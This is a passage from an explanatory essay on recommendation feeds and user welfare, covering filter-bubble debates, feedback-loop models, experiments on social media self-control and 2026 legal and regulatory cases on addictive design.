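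At breakfast the woman prefers sleep to clips, and on the sofa she prefers clips to sleep. She could be well informed and clear-headed both times. She might think carefully in January and decide to watch fewer clips, then think just as carefully in July and decide not to. If so, she has no single reflective preference for a company to discover. This is a serious problem for Harsanyi's true preferences and for extrapolated volition, which both depend on her reflection reaching a single answer.

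Frankfurt's theory is less exposed to this objection because it depends on attitudes that people actually have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that people construct their preferences as they go, but they look for stability in the values behind those preferences, so the woman could care about both rest and fun all year while the balance shifted. But people may also construct their values when asked about them. Edelman and colleagues warn that after a long conversation with an AI system, it is hard to distinguish what a user thinks from what she has merely accepted, and moral graph elicitation relies on interviews with a language model. Researchers could test whether the questioning shapes people's values by interviewing the same people twice, with different opening questions, and comparing the values they report.

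### Who may overrule her

An older, liberal objection comes from Isaiah Berlin, who warned in 1958 that someone who claims to know a person's "real" self can ignore what she actually wishes and bully her in the name of that self. An app that ended a user's session in her own interests would do this in a minor way. It might also be wrong about her interests, and it would make the same decision for millions of other people.

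Anderson and colleagues reply that users would choose the well-being mode, hear the reasons for any challenge and remain free to override it. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people, and want providers to have these audited. These safeguards make the mode much easier to defend but also weaken it, because the woman could switch it off in the middle of a clip, as she could with Anwar and colleagues' recommender. If a change to the setting takes effect only the next morning, the app follows her earlier wishes instead of her current ones. She may have agreed to that, as people do when they give a friend their car keys before a party, but a liberal can fairly ask how easily she could withdraw her agreement.

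Role-based norms are meant to keep an assistant from taking sides on choices that the user herself finds hard. A chatbot can stay neutral by setting out the options and leaving the choice to her, but a feed can't, because it has to put something at the top.

### A target that a computer can use

Engineers have the more practical complaint that they can't train a system on "flourishing" until someone turns it into data. A user who watches half-minute clips for two and a half hours every evening gets through 300 a night, or 9,000 a month. The app records what she did with each clip, while a monthly survey gives it only one score for her satisfaction with life. If that score falls, engineers face the *credit-assignment problem*: they have almost no way to tell which clips were responsible, or whether she merely had a bad month at work.

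Anderson and colleagues suggest three ways around this problem, each needing more resources than the last. The first scores each answer for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping a user to tolerate uncertainty. The second trains a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by what users say about them much later. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that the features in the first method still need checking against real outcomes, and that techniques for spreading a late score over earlier steps don't help to decide what the score should measure. They also admit that follow-up data is noisy and raises privacy problems.

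Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can point out that companies already train chatbots on standards such as helpfulness, so a standard need not be harder to compute than a preference. But the comparisons and scores used in that training leave out the reasons that make a value thick. An engineer could fairly say that this part of the proposal changes only the question raters are asked.

When a measure becomes a target, companies have a reason to improve the measure rather than what it measures. If an app's income depended on how well its users said their lives were going, it could earn more by asking them just after a funny clip. Edelman and colleagues list resistance to manipulation among the problems they have not solved.

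## The argument that personalisation isolates people, and the case against it

Even if the woman's video app learned her values, got her to bed on time and left her content with every evening, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein would still see a problem, because people may need things as citizens that they would never ask for as users. In *Republic.com* (2001), he asked whether it is good for democracy when people see, hear and read only what they want. The MIT professor Nicholas Negroponte had called the extreme case the "Daily Me", a news package in which the reader has chosen every part in advance.

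Sunstein (2001) argued in *Democracy and the Internet* that free expression in a diverse society requires two things besides an absence of censorship. People should come across subjects and opinions that they did not choose and may find irritating, and most citizens should have some experiences in common. The US Supreme Court requires governments to keep streets and parks open to speakers, so someone walking to work may meet a protest she would have preferred to avoid. Newspapers and broadcasters do something similar for a whole country. A person leafing through *Time* magazine may read about endangered species in Madagascar, and the lead story on the evening news gives millions of people something to discuss. A perfect filter, which shows each person only what they asked for, removes both the unrequested Madagascar story and the shared lead story.

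Personalisation can leave people worse off even when nobody is deceived or tempted. One of Sunstein's reasons for valuing shared experiences is that people enjoy many things more when others are enjoying them too. Suppose each of 100 people can watch either a favourite programme, worth 5 units, or a presidential debate, worth 3 units plus 0.05 for every other person watching. If they all watch the debate, each gets 3 + 99 × 0.05 = 7.95. If they all watch their favourites, each gets 5, and anyone who switched to the debate alone would get only 3. Everyone could be satisfied with a personalised schedule even though all 100 would gain from watching the debate together, and a survey about individual programmes would not detect that loss.

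*Disease and Cure?*, a review of *Republic.com*, traces the argument to a distinction between consumers, who have wants, and citizens, who also have duties. Another review, from the free-market foundation FEE, describes Sunstein's idea of freedom as the satisfaction of enlightened preferences. But a feed built on the woman's reflective preferences could still fail Sunstein's test, because she might decide, after careful thought, that she has no time for politics.

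Sunstein also worries about *group polarisation*, in which people who lean the same way discuss a question and end up with a more extreme version of their original view. He reports that researchers have found this in over a dozen countries. French citizens, for example, became more critical of American motives for economic aid after discussing them. He gives two explanations. A group that leans one way produces more arguments for that side, so its members hear new reasons to lean further. Members also want the others to think well of them, so they adjust their views towards the group's. He accepts that the result may be good, as it was for the movements against slavery and for civil rights.

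Sunstein has kept to this argument through several books. Zuckerman (2006), in *Cass Sunstein's Infotopia*, describes him as still concerned about ideological cocoons in *Infotopia* but much more enthusiastic about online tools that let groups pool what they know. By *#Republic* (2017), his examples came from social media. In an interview about that book, which Harvard Law School republished, he said he would not claim that people had become more isolated from diverse views, only that many like to isolate themselves. He wanted an "architecture of serendipity", meaning designs that bring people things they did not select.

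### What Pariser changed

The American activist Eli Pariser introduced the term "filter bubble" in 2011, when search engines and social networks had begun to personalise results without users asking. In Outlook Business' *Cause for Concern*, he writes that each person is alone in their bubble, whereas even a golf channel has other viewers. He also writes that the bubble is invisible, while most viewers of a partisan news station know its slant. Course notes from CUNY Graduate Center's *The Filter Bubble* give his third point, that people do not choose to enter the bubble. In a talk transcribed by Digitalcast, Pariser adds that people cannot see what the software has left out.

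According to Matt Schissler, Pariser blames hidden algorithms, while Sunstein blames people's choices about what to read and whom to listen to. In *The Filter Bubble*, Pariser therefore asks companies to make it clear when they are personalising and to let people adjust their own filters, but Sunstein is alarmed by people's power to filter. A feed that followed the woman's written instructions exactly would answer much of Pariser's complaint and could still be a Daily Me. Pariser partly anticipates this, because he also asks citizens to demand content that broadens their horizons even when it makes them uncomfortable.

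### Three claims that can fail separately

The argument that personalisation isolates people combines three claims: that each person's information narrows, that different people's information diverges, and that one or both of these changes harms people or their society. The table shows what two people might see of six topics, A to F.

| First person sees | Second person sees | Topics each person sees | Topics in common |
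|---|---|---|---|
| A to F | A to F | 6 | 6 |
| A, B, C | D, E, F | 3 | 0 |
| A | F | 1 | 0 |
| A | A | 1 | 1 |

The pair in the last row are both in information cocoons, but they have plenty to talk about. The pair in the second row each follow three subjects and have none in common. Evidence of narrow feeds is therefore not evidence of fragmentation. Nor does fragmentation by itself show harm, since a cyclist and an opera lover can get on well without sharing any news.

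Sunstein writes in *#Republic* that "my central claims are not empirical" and concern the kind of culture that suits a democracy (quoted in Weinberger 2017, *Pointing at the Wrong Villain*). No measurement could refute such an ideal, but whether feeds depart from it, and whether that departure makes people more extreme, are empirical questions.

### How a feedback loop can narrow a feed

*Human-AI Coevolution* (2023) describes the loop between a user's clicks and her feed as potentially endless. A small example, which does not use any platform's actual formula, shows how this loop could narrow what she sees.

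An app starts by showing a woman equal numbers of videos on two topics, A and B. She clicks on 60 per cent of the A videos she sees and 40 per cent of the B videos, and her tastes never change. After each round, the app multiplies each topic's share of the feed by her click rate for that topic, then rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent. In the first round, 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, which rescale to 60 and 40 per cent. In the second, 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, which rescale to about 69 and 31 per cent.

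| Round | Share of A | Share of B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 3 | 77% | 23% |
| 4 | 84% | 16% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |

After ten rounds, A fills 98 per cent of the feed, though she has never liked it more than one and a half times as much as B. B would take over just as quickly for someone with the opposite tastes, so the loop can turn a modest difference between two people into nearly separate feeds.

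This result depends on the app responding to the total number of clicks on each topic without correcting for how often it showed the topic. If it set the shares in proportion to her click rates, the feed would stay at 60/40. The example also assumes that she never tires of A. If her click rate for A fell steadily as she saw more of it, and reached 40 per cent when A filled three-quarters of the feed, the narrowing would stop there. Variety that doesn't depend on her clicks would also limit the narrowing. If the app always divided a fifth of the feed equally between the topics, A's share would level off at about 76 per cent.

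### The model of Piao and colleagues

In 2023, Jinghua Piao and colleagues at Tsinghua University built a fuller model of this loop, which tracks how four forces affect the variety in a user's feed over time. Through *similarity-based matching*, the algorithm recommends items similar to those the user has already seen. *Positive feedback*, such as a like, strengthens this matching, and *negative feedback*, such as a thumbs-down, weakens it. *Self-exploration* is the user's own random sampling of other subjects.

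According to the Tsinghua University paper *How do we get stuck in dead ends on online information platforms?*, matching and positive feedback push a user towards an information cocoon, while negative feedback and exploration lead out of it. The model has three states (diversification, partial information cocoons and deep information cocoons) separated by *critical transitions*, which are changes of state at a threshold, as when water freezes. Close to the threshold, slightly stronger matching could move a user from a varied feed into a cocoon, while slightly more exploration could prevent this. Yong Li, one of the researchers, thinks individuals will struggle to escape alone and calls for government regulation. On most platforms, people rarely use the feedback buttons, which supports his worry.

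The researchers also measured narrowing in records from a video service and Microsoft News. They used *entropy*, a measure of how evenly a person's information is spread over topics. If topic c makes up a fraction f(c) of what she sees, then

entropy = −Σ f(c) × log f(c)

With two topics and logarithms to base 2, an even feed has an entropy of 1, a 60/40 feed has 0.97 and an 88/12 feed has about 0.53. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua team reaches milestone in complex socio-technical system* reports that entropy fell for more than 57 per cent of active users over a year. (It gives the size of the data as 570 million users, whereas the university's other article speaks of more than 500 million records, which is a very different quantity.)

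The 57 per cent figure is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it includes falls of any size, and entropy would fall for about half of people if it drifted at random. The figure also doesn't show what caused the falls. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles* that variety can fall because a system has learned what someone likes, or because of how that person behaves. For example, a new user who tries everything and then settles on cookery and chess will have a narrower feed, which may suit her better.

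Feng and colleagues propose testing for a bubble by asking whether a user who wants variety can get it. They had a language model play 200 users of film and book recommenders for eight rounds, first with instructions to explore and then to rely on the system. Their measure divides the number of categories shown to the explorers by the number shown to the passive users. A score of 1 would mean that trying to explore made no difference, which they treat as the worst bubble. In one comparison, changing users' behaviour affected variety more than changing the algorithm.

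They also found that adding a few random recommendations did not help users escape. But the measure may partly explain this, because random items can add variety for both groups and leave the ratio unchanged. A service that showed every category to everybody would also score 1, even though it would not be a bubble.

Similarity matching can also confine readers who have no preferences. Hou, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cocoons in Online Navigation*, studied the links to recommended articles on the website of the journal *Science*. They defined a cocoon as a set of pages that all lead to one another, with no link leading out. They found 96 such sets, which together held only 350 of the 7,730 articles. A simulated reader who followed links at random for 7,730 clicks spent about 95 per cent of visits inside these sets and saw fewer than 1 per cent of the articles. If the links had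 been random, the reader would have seen about 63 per cent.

Cocoons of this kind form because similarity is mutual. Two articles that closely resemble a third probably resemble each other too, so their lists of recommendations point back into the same small group. Real readers can search for something else or close the page, so the simulation shows that the links can keep leading back to the same articles, but not that real readers get stuck there. The simulated reader also had the same links to follow as everyone else, so the narrowing happened without personalisation.

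### People who choose for themselves

The media scholar Axel Bruns argues in *Are Filter Bubbles Real?* (2019) that critics have greatly overstated the influence of filter bubbles and echo chambers. People themselves seek out sources and company they find agreeable. In his view, blaming algorithms distracts from the growth of extreme partisanship, which can thrive among people who know what the other side thinks.

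Some evidence from television suggests that people's own choices can divide audiences without personalisation. Sunstein reported in 2001 that more than half of the ten highest-rated programmes among African Americans were among the ten least popular with white viewers, although no software had chosen programmes for each household. Weinberger recalls that his parents took the newspaper closest to their politics, and that he generally turned the page when it covered unfamiliar places. A fair comparison would therefore be between a personalised feed and the media people actually used before, which may have been less varied than Sunstein supposes.

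If people mostly isolate themselves, Pariser is wrong about the cause, but Sunstein may still be right about the danger, because his argument rests on people's own choices. Some recommenders may even work against people's habits. The European Research Council's *News beyond the echo chamber* (2025) describes research by Damian Trilling, who finds that some news recommenders narrow the range of topics and viewpoints readers see, while others broaden it. Readers also decide how closely to follow the suggestions.

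### Feeds that make people more alike

Many recommenders predict what one person will like from what similar people liked. This can produce *homogenisation*, in which users with different tastes consume increasingly similar things.

In the two-topic example, suppose one woman clicks on 70 per cent of A videos and 30 per cent of B videos, and another clicks on 45 per cent of A and 55 per cent of B. An app that pools their clicks and shows both the same feed will give A a share of about 82 per cent after five rounds. The second woman prefers B but sees little of it, because her preference is weaker than the first woman's preference for A. Both women's feeds have narrowed, but they still see the same videos as each other.

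In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Allison Chaney and colleagues (2018) simulated the more realistic case in which recommenders learn from behaviour that earlier recommendations have already influenced. This made the simulated users behave more alike than their tastes justified, without a matching gain in how well the items suited them.

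Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon tested the first two claims separately in *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024). They measured how varied each simulated user's consumption was and how much users differed from one another. Standard algorithms mainly made users' consumption more alike and had little effect on the variety within it. If real platforms worked this way, both the narrowing claim and the divergence claim would be largely false. But the users were simulated, and the results could differ in a model where people's tastes overlap more or the algorithm pools less data across users.

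### Contact that makes things worse

Sunstein expects people to become more moderate and more understanding when they meet opposing views. Chris Bail and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Exposure to Opposing Views on Social Media Can Increase Political Polarization*. They paid American Twitter users to spend a month following an automated account that reposted messages from the other political side. Republicans who did so became more conservative. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but the change was too small to rule out chance. The study measured political opinions rather than dislike of opponents, so it is only indirect evidence about affective polarisation.

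In *How Digital Media Drive Affective Polarization Through Partisan Sorting*, Petter Törnberg (2022) suggests why wider contact might increase that dislike. People who disagree about politics in a small town may still share a church, a football team and a taste in music, and these ties soften the conflict. Online, they meet many people from elsewhere and tend to pick up habits and opinions from those on their own political side. In his simulation, this contact beyond the neighbourhood gradually aligns all their differences with party, a process that isolation would slow. Eventually, a stranger's music or car seems to reveal which side she is on.

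Contact can also be hostile from the start. Zuckerman recounts that early research found political bloggers linking to the other side, but Eszter Hargittai later found that many of the links were dismissive.

Sunstein can reasonably reply that a month of reposted messages from politicians is a poor substitute for a conversation, and even less like years of living on the same street and watching the same evening news. Group polarisation and hostile contact can also combine. Members of a like-minded group may spend the day sharing their opponents' most foolish posts, so that they see a great deal from the other side but hear only their friends' opinion of it.

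### Whether like-minded company is bad

Weinberger, who studies how the internet changes ideas, doubts the third claim for a different reason. He argues that almost all progress in a field comes from people who agree on its basics. Climate scientists improve their models by talking to other climate scientists, and judged by links to opposing views, their mailing list would look as closed as one for climate change deniers. He thinks some echo chambers are a problem because their members are wrong, and that mixing with outsiders won't reliably correct them.

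Sunstein accepts part of this criticism. He values groups in which people who are often ignored can develop their ideas, as long as the members don't isolate themselves for long. He prefers voluntary remedies, such as magazines with opposing views linking to each other's websites, and concedes that there may be no useful cure. Weinberger replies that people who avoid opposing views will ignore the links too. The libertarian Cato Institute objects to any government remedy, because speaking and reading are protected freedoms and the harm is so far only alleged.

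### What each side predicts

The positions disagree about what would happen if a platform changed its feed, which makes it possible to test them.

| Change | Prediction from the isolation argument | Prediction from its critics |
|---|---|---|
| Replace ranking with posts from followed accounts only | Pariser: people see a wider range | Bruns: people still see mostly what they have chosen |
| Switch on personalised recommendations | Two users' feeds have less in common | Chaney and colleagues: the feeds have more in common |
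| Add posts from political opponents | Sunstein: views moderate and understanding grows | Bail and colleagues: views may harden |

Pariser and Sunstein also disagree about giving users more control over their feeds. Pariser expects people to be better off once they can see and adjust the filter, while Sunstein expects many to use the controls to filter out more content.

Field experiments and audits of real feeds can test these predictions. They are most informative when they compare what a person sees through the recommender with what the same person would have seen without it. A narrow feed alone is little evidence that the recommender isolates people, because those who choose sources they agree with would see a narrow range with or without an algorithm.

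## How much social media use is a failure of self-control?

If behaviour reveals what is good for people, the woman with the video app should turn down a lock that shuts it at ten o'clock, because the lock could only stop her from doing something she wants to do. An evening without the app would leave her worse off. If she has a self-control problem and knows it, she should want the lock, use it and feel no worse afterwards. Economists have tested these predictions by offering people such locks, paying them to cut down and having them leave a platform.

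### Paying people to use their phones less

The most detailed test is in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults in spring 2020 through Facebook and Instagram adverts that did not mention phone use. Each participant installed an Android app that logged screen time. Participants spent an average of 333 minutes a day on their phones, including 153 minutes on the six apps studied: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

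For three weeks, a random quarter of the participants earned $50 for each hour by which they cut their average daily use of the six apps below a benchmark based on their past use, up to $150. This came to $2.50 for every hour they gave up. They learned about the payment three weeks before it began.

Separately, a randomly chosen 60 per cent of participants could set daily time limits on their apps. They received no payment for setting limits, although the survey asked how long they would like to spend on each app and encouraged them to enter those figures as their limits. Changes took effect the next day, so people could not raise a limit on the day they reached it. Depending on their group, people who reached a limit could get extra time immediately, after a wait of up to 20 minutes, or not at all.

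The payment measures *habit formation*, which means that using something today makes a person want it more later. If habit keeps people on their phones, a temporary payment should still have some effect after it ends, because they have lost part of the habit. Someone with a self-control problem but no habit would return to her old use as soon as the payment stopped. The limits measure self-control problems that people know they have, because those people will want to set limits. Someone who has only a habit has no reason to limit herself.

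| Three-week period | Effect of the payment on daily use |
|---|---|
| After the announcement, before the payment began | −5 minutes |
| While the payment ran | −56 minutes |
| The next three weeks | −19 minutes |
| The three weeks after that | −12 minutes |

The lasting effect suggests that these apps form habits. The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks. In the last three of those weeks, 78 per cent of the people who could set limits still had one that would have reduced their original use. On average, they would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks, and 58 per cent would give up some money.

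People pay to limit their own social media use, which counts against inferring welfare from watch time. This is still consistent with Gul and Pesendorfer's view, because they would treat setting a limit as another choice for economists to study.

The results also fit poorly with the theory of rational addiction. The theory predicts that a farsighted user would cut down as soon as she heard about the payment, to weaken her habit before each hour began to cost her $2.50. Use fell by 5 minutes a day in the three weeks before the payment began, but mostly in the first half, whereas the theory predicts a larger fall as the payment approaches. The fall in the second half was only 12 per cent of what Allcott and colleagues' model predicts for fully farsighted people. Yet participants predicted quite accurately that the payment would have a lasting effect, so they seem to have known about their habits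 but not acted on that knowledge.

Participants were less accurate about temptation. Those with neither the payment nor the limits underestimated their use of the apps over the next three weeks by about 6 minutes a day, even though they had just seen their past use in the survey. Allcott and colleagues infer that people foresee about three-quarters of their temptation, which makes them closer to sophisticated than naive.

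### How 22 minutes becomes 31 per cent

Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of the time people spend on the six apps. Their estimate is about twice the reduction they observed, because they also count the effect of self-control problems on habits.

In the first three weeks, the limits reduced use by 24.3 minutes a day, and the main estimate assumes that they removed temptation completely. But someone who uses an app less also forms less of a habit. The researchers estimated from the way the payment's effect faded that cutting use by one minute a day in one three-week period reduces it by 0.34 minutes in the next and 0.10 in the one after that. Over all later periods, these effects add up to about 0.49 minutes. A lasting cut of one minute therefore leads to a further cut of 0.49, which leads to another of 0.24, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.49),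 or about 1.96 minutes. Multiplying 24.3 by 1.96 gives about 48 minutes, or 31 per cent of 153.

The researchers measured the 24 minutes but only predicted the doubling, and their data give some reason to doubt that prediction. If weaker habits were adding to the effect of the limits, the effect should have grown over time. Instead it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week, perhaps because people lost motivation. There are also reasons to think 31 per cent is too low. Many people could extend their limits, so the limits probably left some temptation in place, and most of the alternative assumptions the researchers tried gave larger estimates.

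Participants' own answers imply a smaller figure, roughly a fifth of use across the whole sample. About 58 per cent said they used their phones too much, and on average these people would ideally have cut their use by 34 per cent. However, the question covered all phone use, not only social media.

The effect of temptation also varies widely between people. In the researchers' model, removing it would cut use by less than 10 minutes a day for 26 per cent of participants and by more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. If a platform adjusted everyone's feed based on the average, it would overcorrect for people who have little trouble with self-control.

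Roughly half of the time that the limits cut from the six apps went to other apps on the same phone, and people reported spending about 4 minutes more on the six apps on other devices. The study also took place early in the coronavirus pandemic, when 88 per cent of participants said they were using their phones more than usual. TikTok was not among the six apps. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital addiction*, a policy brief from June 2026, still attributes about a third of social media use to digital addiction, but it relies on the same 2020 experiment.

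### A large share of time and a small loss

The experiment also gives a rough estimate, in dollars, of what the unwanted time costs people. A payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes, so a cut of 24.3 minutes corresponds to about $1.09 an hour. A tax of that size would bring people's use down to the level they would choose in advance.

Unwanted use costs a person about half of $1.09 an hour on average, because the first unwanted minute is almost worth having and only the last one costs her the full rate. Over 24.3 unwanted minutes a day, the loss comes to $0.22, or $4.62 in three weeks, which is close to the $4.20 that people would give up to keep the limits. Across 240 million American social media users, it adds up to about $19 billion a year.

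By these figures, a company that assumes its users want every minute they spend on its platform is wrong about a large share of that time, but the typical user loses less than the price of a coffee each week. Allcott and colleagues warn that they could not measure how the effects build up over years. After a long period of lighter use, people might feel calmer or miss their friends.

### How people feel when they stop

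The people who received the payment cut their use by more than a third and scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. If people's use reflected what was best for them, cutting it that much should have made them feel worse. People with limits scored 0.04 standard deviations higher, which could easily be chance.

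The improvement came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Allcott and colleagues found no clear change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The evidence for the 0.09 figure is also weaker when they adjust for the number of outcomes they tested. The prospect of earning up to $150 may also have cheered people up.

In an earlier experiment, Allcott, Braghieri, Eichmeyer and Gentzkow (2020) found that having people deactivate their Facebook accounts for about four weeks cut Facebook use by 60 minutes a day and again raised well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. The similar results are reassuring, but people in both experiments knew they were cutting down, and some may have reported the benefits they expected.

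Deactivation is also an imprecise test of self-control because it removes wanted and unwanted use together. If a third of someone's Facebook use is unwanted and the rest is valuable, the gain from losing the unwanted part may offset the loss of the rest. A small average improvement from deactivation is therefore compatible with a serious self-control problem, but harder to reconcile with the claim that every hour people spend on Facebook makes them better off.

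The limits and the payment both improved a combined index of addiction and well-being two to three times as much among people who had expressed above-average interest in cutting down as among other people. Users who say they want to watch less are probably not just giving a respectable answer, and this is evidence that their stated preferences contain information about self-control that a company could use.

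### When everyone would rather leave

Someone with perfect self-control can still spend time on a platform that she wishes did not exist. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in experiments on TikTok and Instagram with American college students. The experiments measured how much students valued the platforms when others kept using them, and how much they would value having everyone leave.

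According to a brief on an early version of *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, on average users would need to be paid $59 to deactivate TikTok if others in their network stayed, but would pay $28 to have everyone, including themselves, deactivate it. For Instagram, the average figures were $47 and $10.

Suppose one student has the average values for TikTok, and count her present situation, in which she and everyone else use it, as zero.

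| Situation | Value to her |
|---|---|
| She and the others use TikTok | $0 |
| She leaves and the others stay | −$59 |
| She and the others leave | $28 |

She is off TikTok in both of the last two situations, but their value to her differs by $87. This difference is the cost to her of being without TikTok while everyone around her has it. She may miss out on jokes and plans, or just worry that she is. The same calculation gives $57 for Instagram.

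Economists usually measure what a product is worth to someone by how much she would have to be paid to give it up while everyone else keeps it. By this measure, TikTok benefits the student by $59. Compared with a world without TikTok, it harms her by $28. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*, in which active users of a product would prefer it not to exist.

Her behaviour cannot reveal the trap, because she never gets to choose whether everyone leaves. She opens the app every day and would turn down $50 to quit. Survey answers can mislead too. She can truthfully say both that she would miss her account and that she would prefer a world without TikTok, so a company that asked only about her account would conclude that she was content. Asking whether each video was worth her time would not correct the mistake, since she may enjoy the videos and still want everyone to stop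 watching them.

A time limit would not help her either, because the less time she spends on TikTok while others are using it, the more she misses. The students would have to leave together, or someone would have to make them leave.

The size of the trap is uncertain. The brief on the early version reports that 64 per cent of active TikTok users and 48 per cent of active Instagram users were worse off because the platforms existed, while Tech and Social Cohesion's *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, which summarises a 2024 draft, gives 60 and 46 per cent. Students who share classes and parties probably lose more by being offline than most adults would. Some may also want others to leave because they disapprove of TikTok, rather than because they would be happier themselves. A platform with a chronological feed could also create a trap, since the trap doesn't depend on how the feed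 is ranked.

Traps and self-control problems can make each other worse. Allcott and colleagues' estimate leaves out the effect of one person's use on another's. If a woman who can't stop posting draws her friends back to the app, her self-control problem increases their screen time as well as her own.

### Habit, weak self-control and addiction

People often say "I'm addicted to my phone" whether they mean a habit, a self-control problem or an addiction. A woman who opens an app whenever the kettle boils has a habit, and she may be happy with it. If she regularly stays for an hour after planning to stay for ten minutes, she has a self-control problem. Clinicians reserve the word "addiction" for something more serious. *Self-Control in Cyberspace* (2019) distinguishes everyday struggles with devices from severe breakdowns of self-regulation, which cause distress or impair important parts of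 a person's life.

Economists use the word "addiction" more loosely. Allcott and colleagues define it as habit formation combined with self-control problems, so their 31 per cent is a share of the time people spend on apps, not the share of people who are ill. The World Health Organization listed gaming disorder as a medical condition in 2018, but playing video games is a different activity from using social media.

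Everyday struggles with self-control are common. *Self-Control in Cyberspace* cites a survey in which 64 per cent of smartphone users felt they overused their devices and 60 per cent wanted to change their habits. Estimates of how many people have more serious problems depend heavily on the threshold researchers use. Allcott and colleagues gave participants 16 questions, adapted from two established addiction scales, that covered milder symptoms such as using a phone to change one's mood and more severe ones such as withdrawal, relapse and conflict with other parts of life.

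| Answer in the first survey | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Use their phone too much | about 58% |
| Often or always have at least one milder symptom | 84% |
| Often or always have at least one more severe symptom | 41% |
| Often or always have a given severe symptom, on average | 11% |
| Think their phone makes their life worse | 19% |

The share of people who count as addicted ranges from about one in ten to almost everybody, depending on which row one chooses. None of the rows is a rate of clinical addiction, since a questionnaire about symptoms is not a diagnosis, and the participants were not representative of Americans. Many more people said they used their phones too much than said their phones made their lives worse, so someone who calls herself addicted may be describing a habit she would like to change. A company or a court would need to know more before treating her as ill.

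### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman known in court as K.G.M. She said she had used YouTube and Instagram compulsively from a young age and that this had contributed to depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jury found that the companies had designed and run their platforms negligently and failed to warn users of the risks. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and held Meta responsible for 70 per cent.

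The case was about the design of the apps, because American law generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Meta replied that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app". In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July.

No other individual's claim of this kind has reached a verdict in Los Angeles. The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media's harms* (2026) reports that Snap, TikTok and YouTube settled one individual's case planned for trial in August, and the plaintiff then dropped the remaining claims against Meta. It also reports that a trial of claims by American states opened in California that month, but Meta settled after several days, agreeing to change Facebook and Instagram for teenagers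 and to pay up to about $18 billion. The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials* (2026) reports that $5 billion of this depends on YouTube, TikTok and Snap reaching similar agreements with the states.

The second Los Angeles trial, which combined the claims of two teenagers, ended during jury selection. Meta settled with both, and Snap did the same on 2 November, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. Young people and their families have filed more than 3,300 such lawsuits in California's state courts, and more than 1,000 school districts across the country have also sued social media companies. Juries in New Mexico have also found against Meta, but those cases concerned sexual exploitation and data privacy, so they have little bearing on self-control.

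The March verdict is evidence about one woman and two companies. After hearing about her life and the companies' conduct, a majority of the jurors, but not all, blamed the companies. FOX 11's *Jury announces verdict in LA social media addiction trial* (2026) reports that the defence questioned whether "social media addiction" is scientifically valid and blamed alleged abuse by her parents. A jury can weigh these explanations, but it can't observe how she would have grown up without Instagram. Experiments address this problem by comparing groups of people, but they estimate an average effect rather than the effect on a particular person.

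The verdict also does not show how common such harm is, or how much of it comes from the recommender rather than from likes, notifications or autoplay. Settlements are even weaker evidence, because a company may pay to avoid the cost and risk of a trial.

But the small average effects in the experiments don't show that the jury was wrong. Allcott and colleagues studied adults aged 18 to 64, whereas K.G.M. was a child when she started using the apps. A small average effect can also include serious harm to a minority. If an app lowered the well-being of one user in fifty by a full standard deviation and didn't affect the rest, the average would fall by 0.02 standard deviations, less than a quarter of the effect in the deactivation experiment.

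### European cases on addictive design

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, so regulators do not have to prove that an app harmed a particular person. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke this law. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports the Commission's view that endless scrolling can put people into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to fight them.

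In July, the Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Facebook and Instagram, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). *Press-Release Governance* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) reports that the Commission wants Meta to turn off infinite scroll and autoplay by default, add real breaks and make its recommender less focused on engagement. The article calls the legal basis "contestable". In September, a Commission spokesperson said that neither Meta nor TikTok had offered enough to close the cases (Eunews, 2026).

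In a further finding against TikTok in November, the Commission objected that the "For You" feed keeps serving more of whatever a person watches, including videos about sadness or body image. According to the Czech news report *TikTok porušuje nařízení a vede uživatele do „králičích nor“, míní EK*, from ČT24, the Commission believes that pressing "not interested" may not change the feed, because the algorithm gives watch time more weight than the user's wish to see less. The Commission wants TikTok to give more weight to explicit preferences and to stop using watch time to choose videos.

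The Commission has thus sided with stated preferences over one kind of revealed preference. Kleinberg and colleagues' model gives a reason to distrust watch time when content is very moreish, but a feed that dropped watch time and ranked by other behavioural signals, such as likes and replies, could still favour the car-park argument. Like the earlier findings, this one is preliminary, and TikTok can respond before the Commission decides whether to impose a fine of up to 6 per cent of its owner's worldwide annual turnover.

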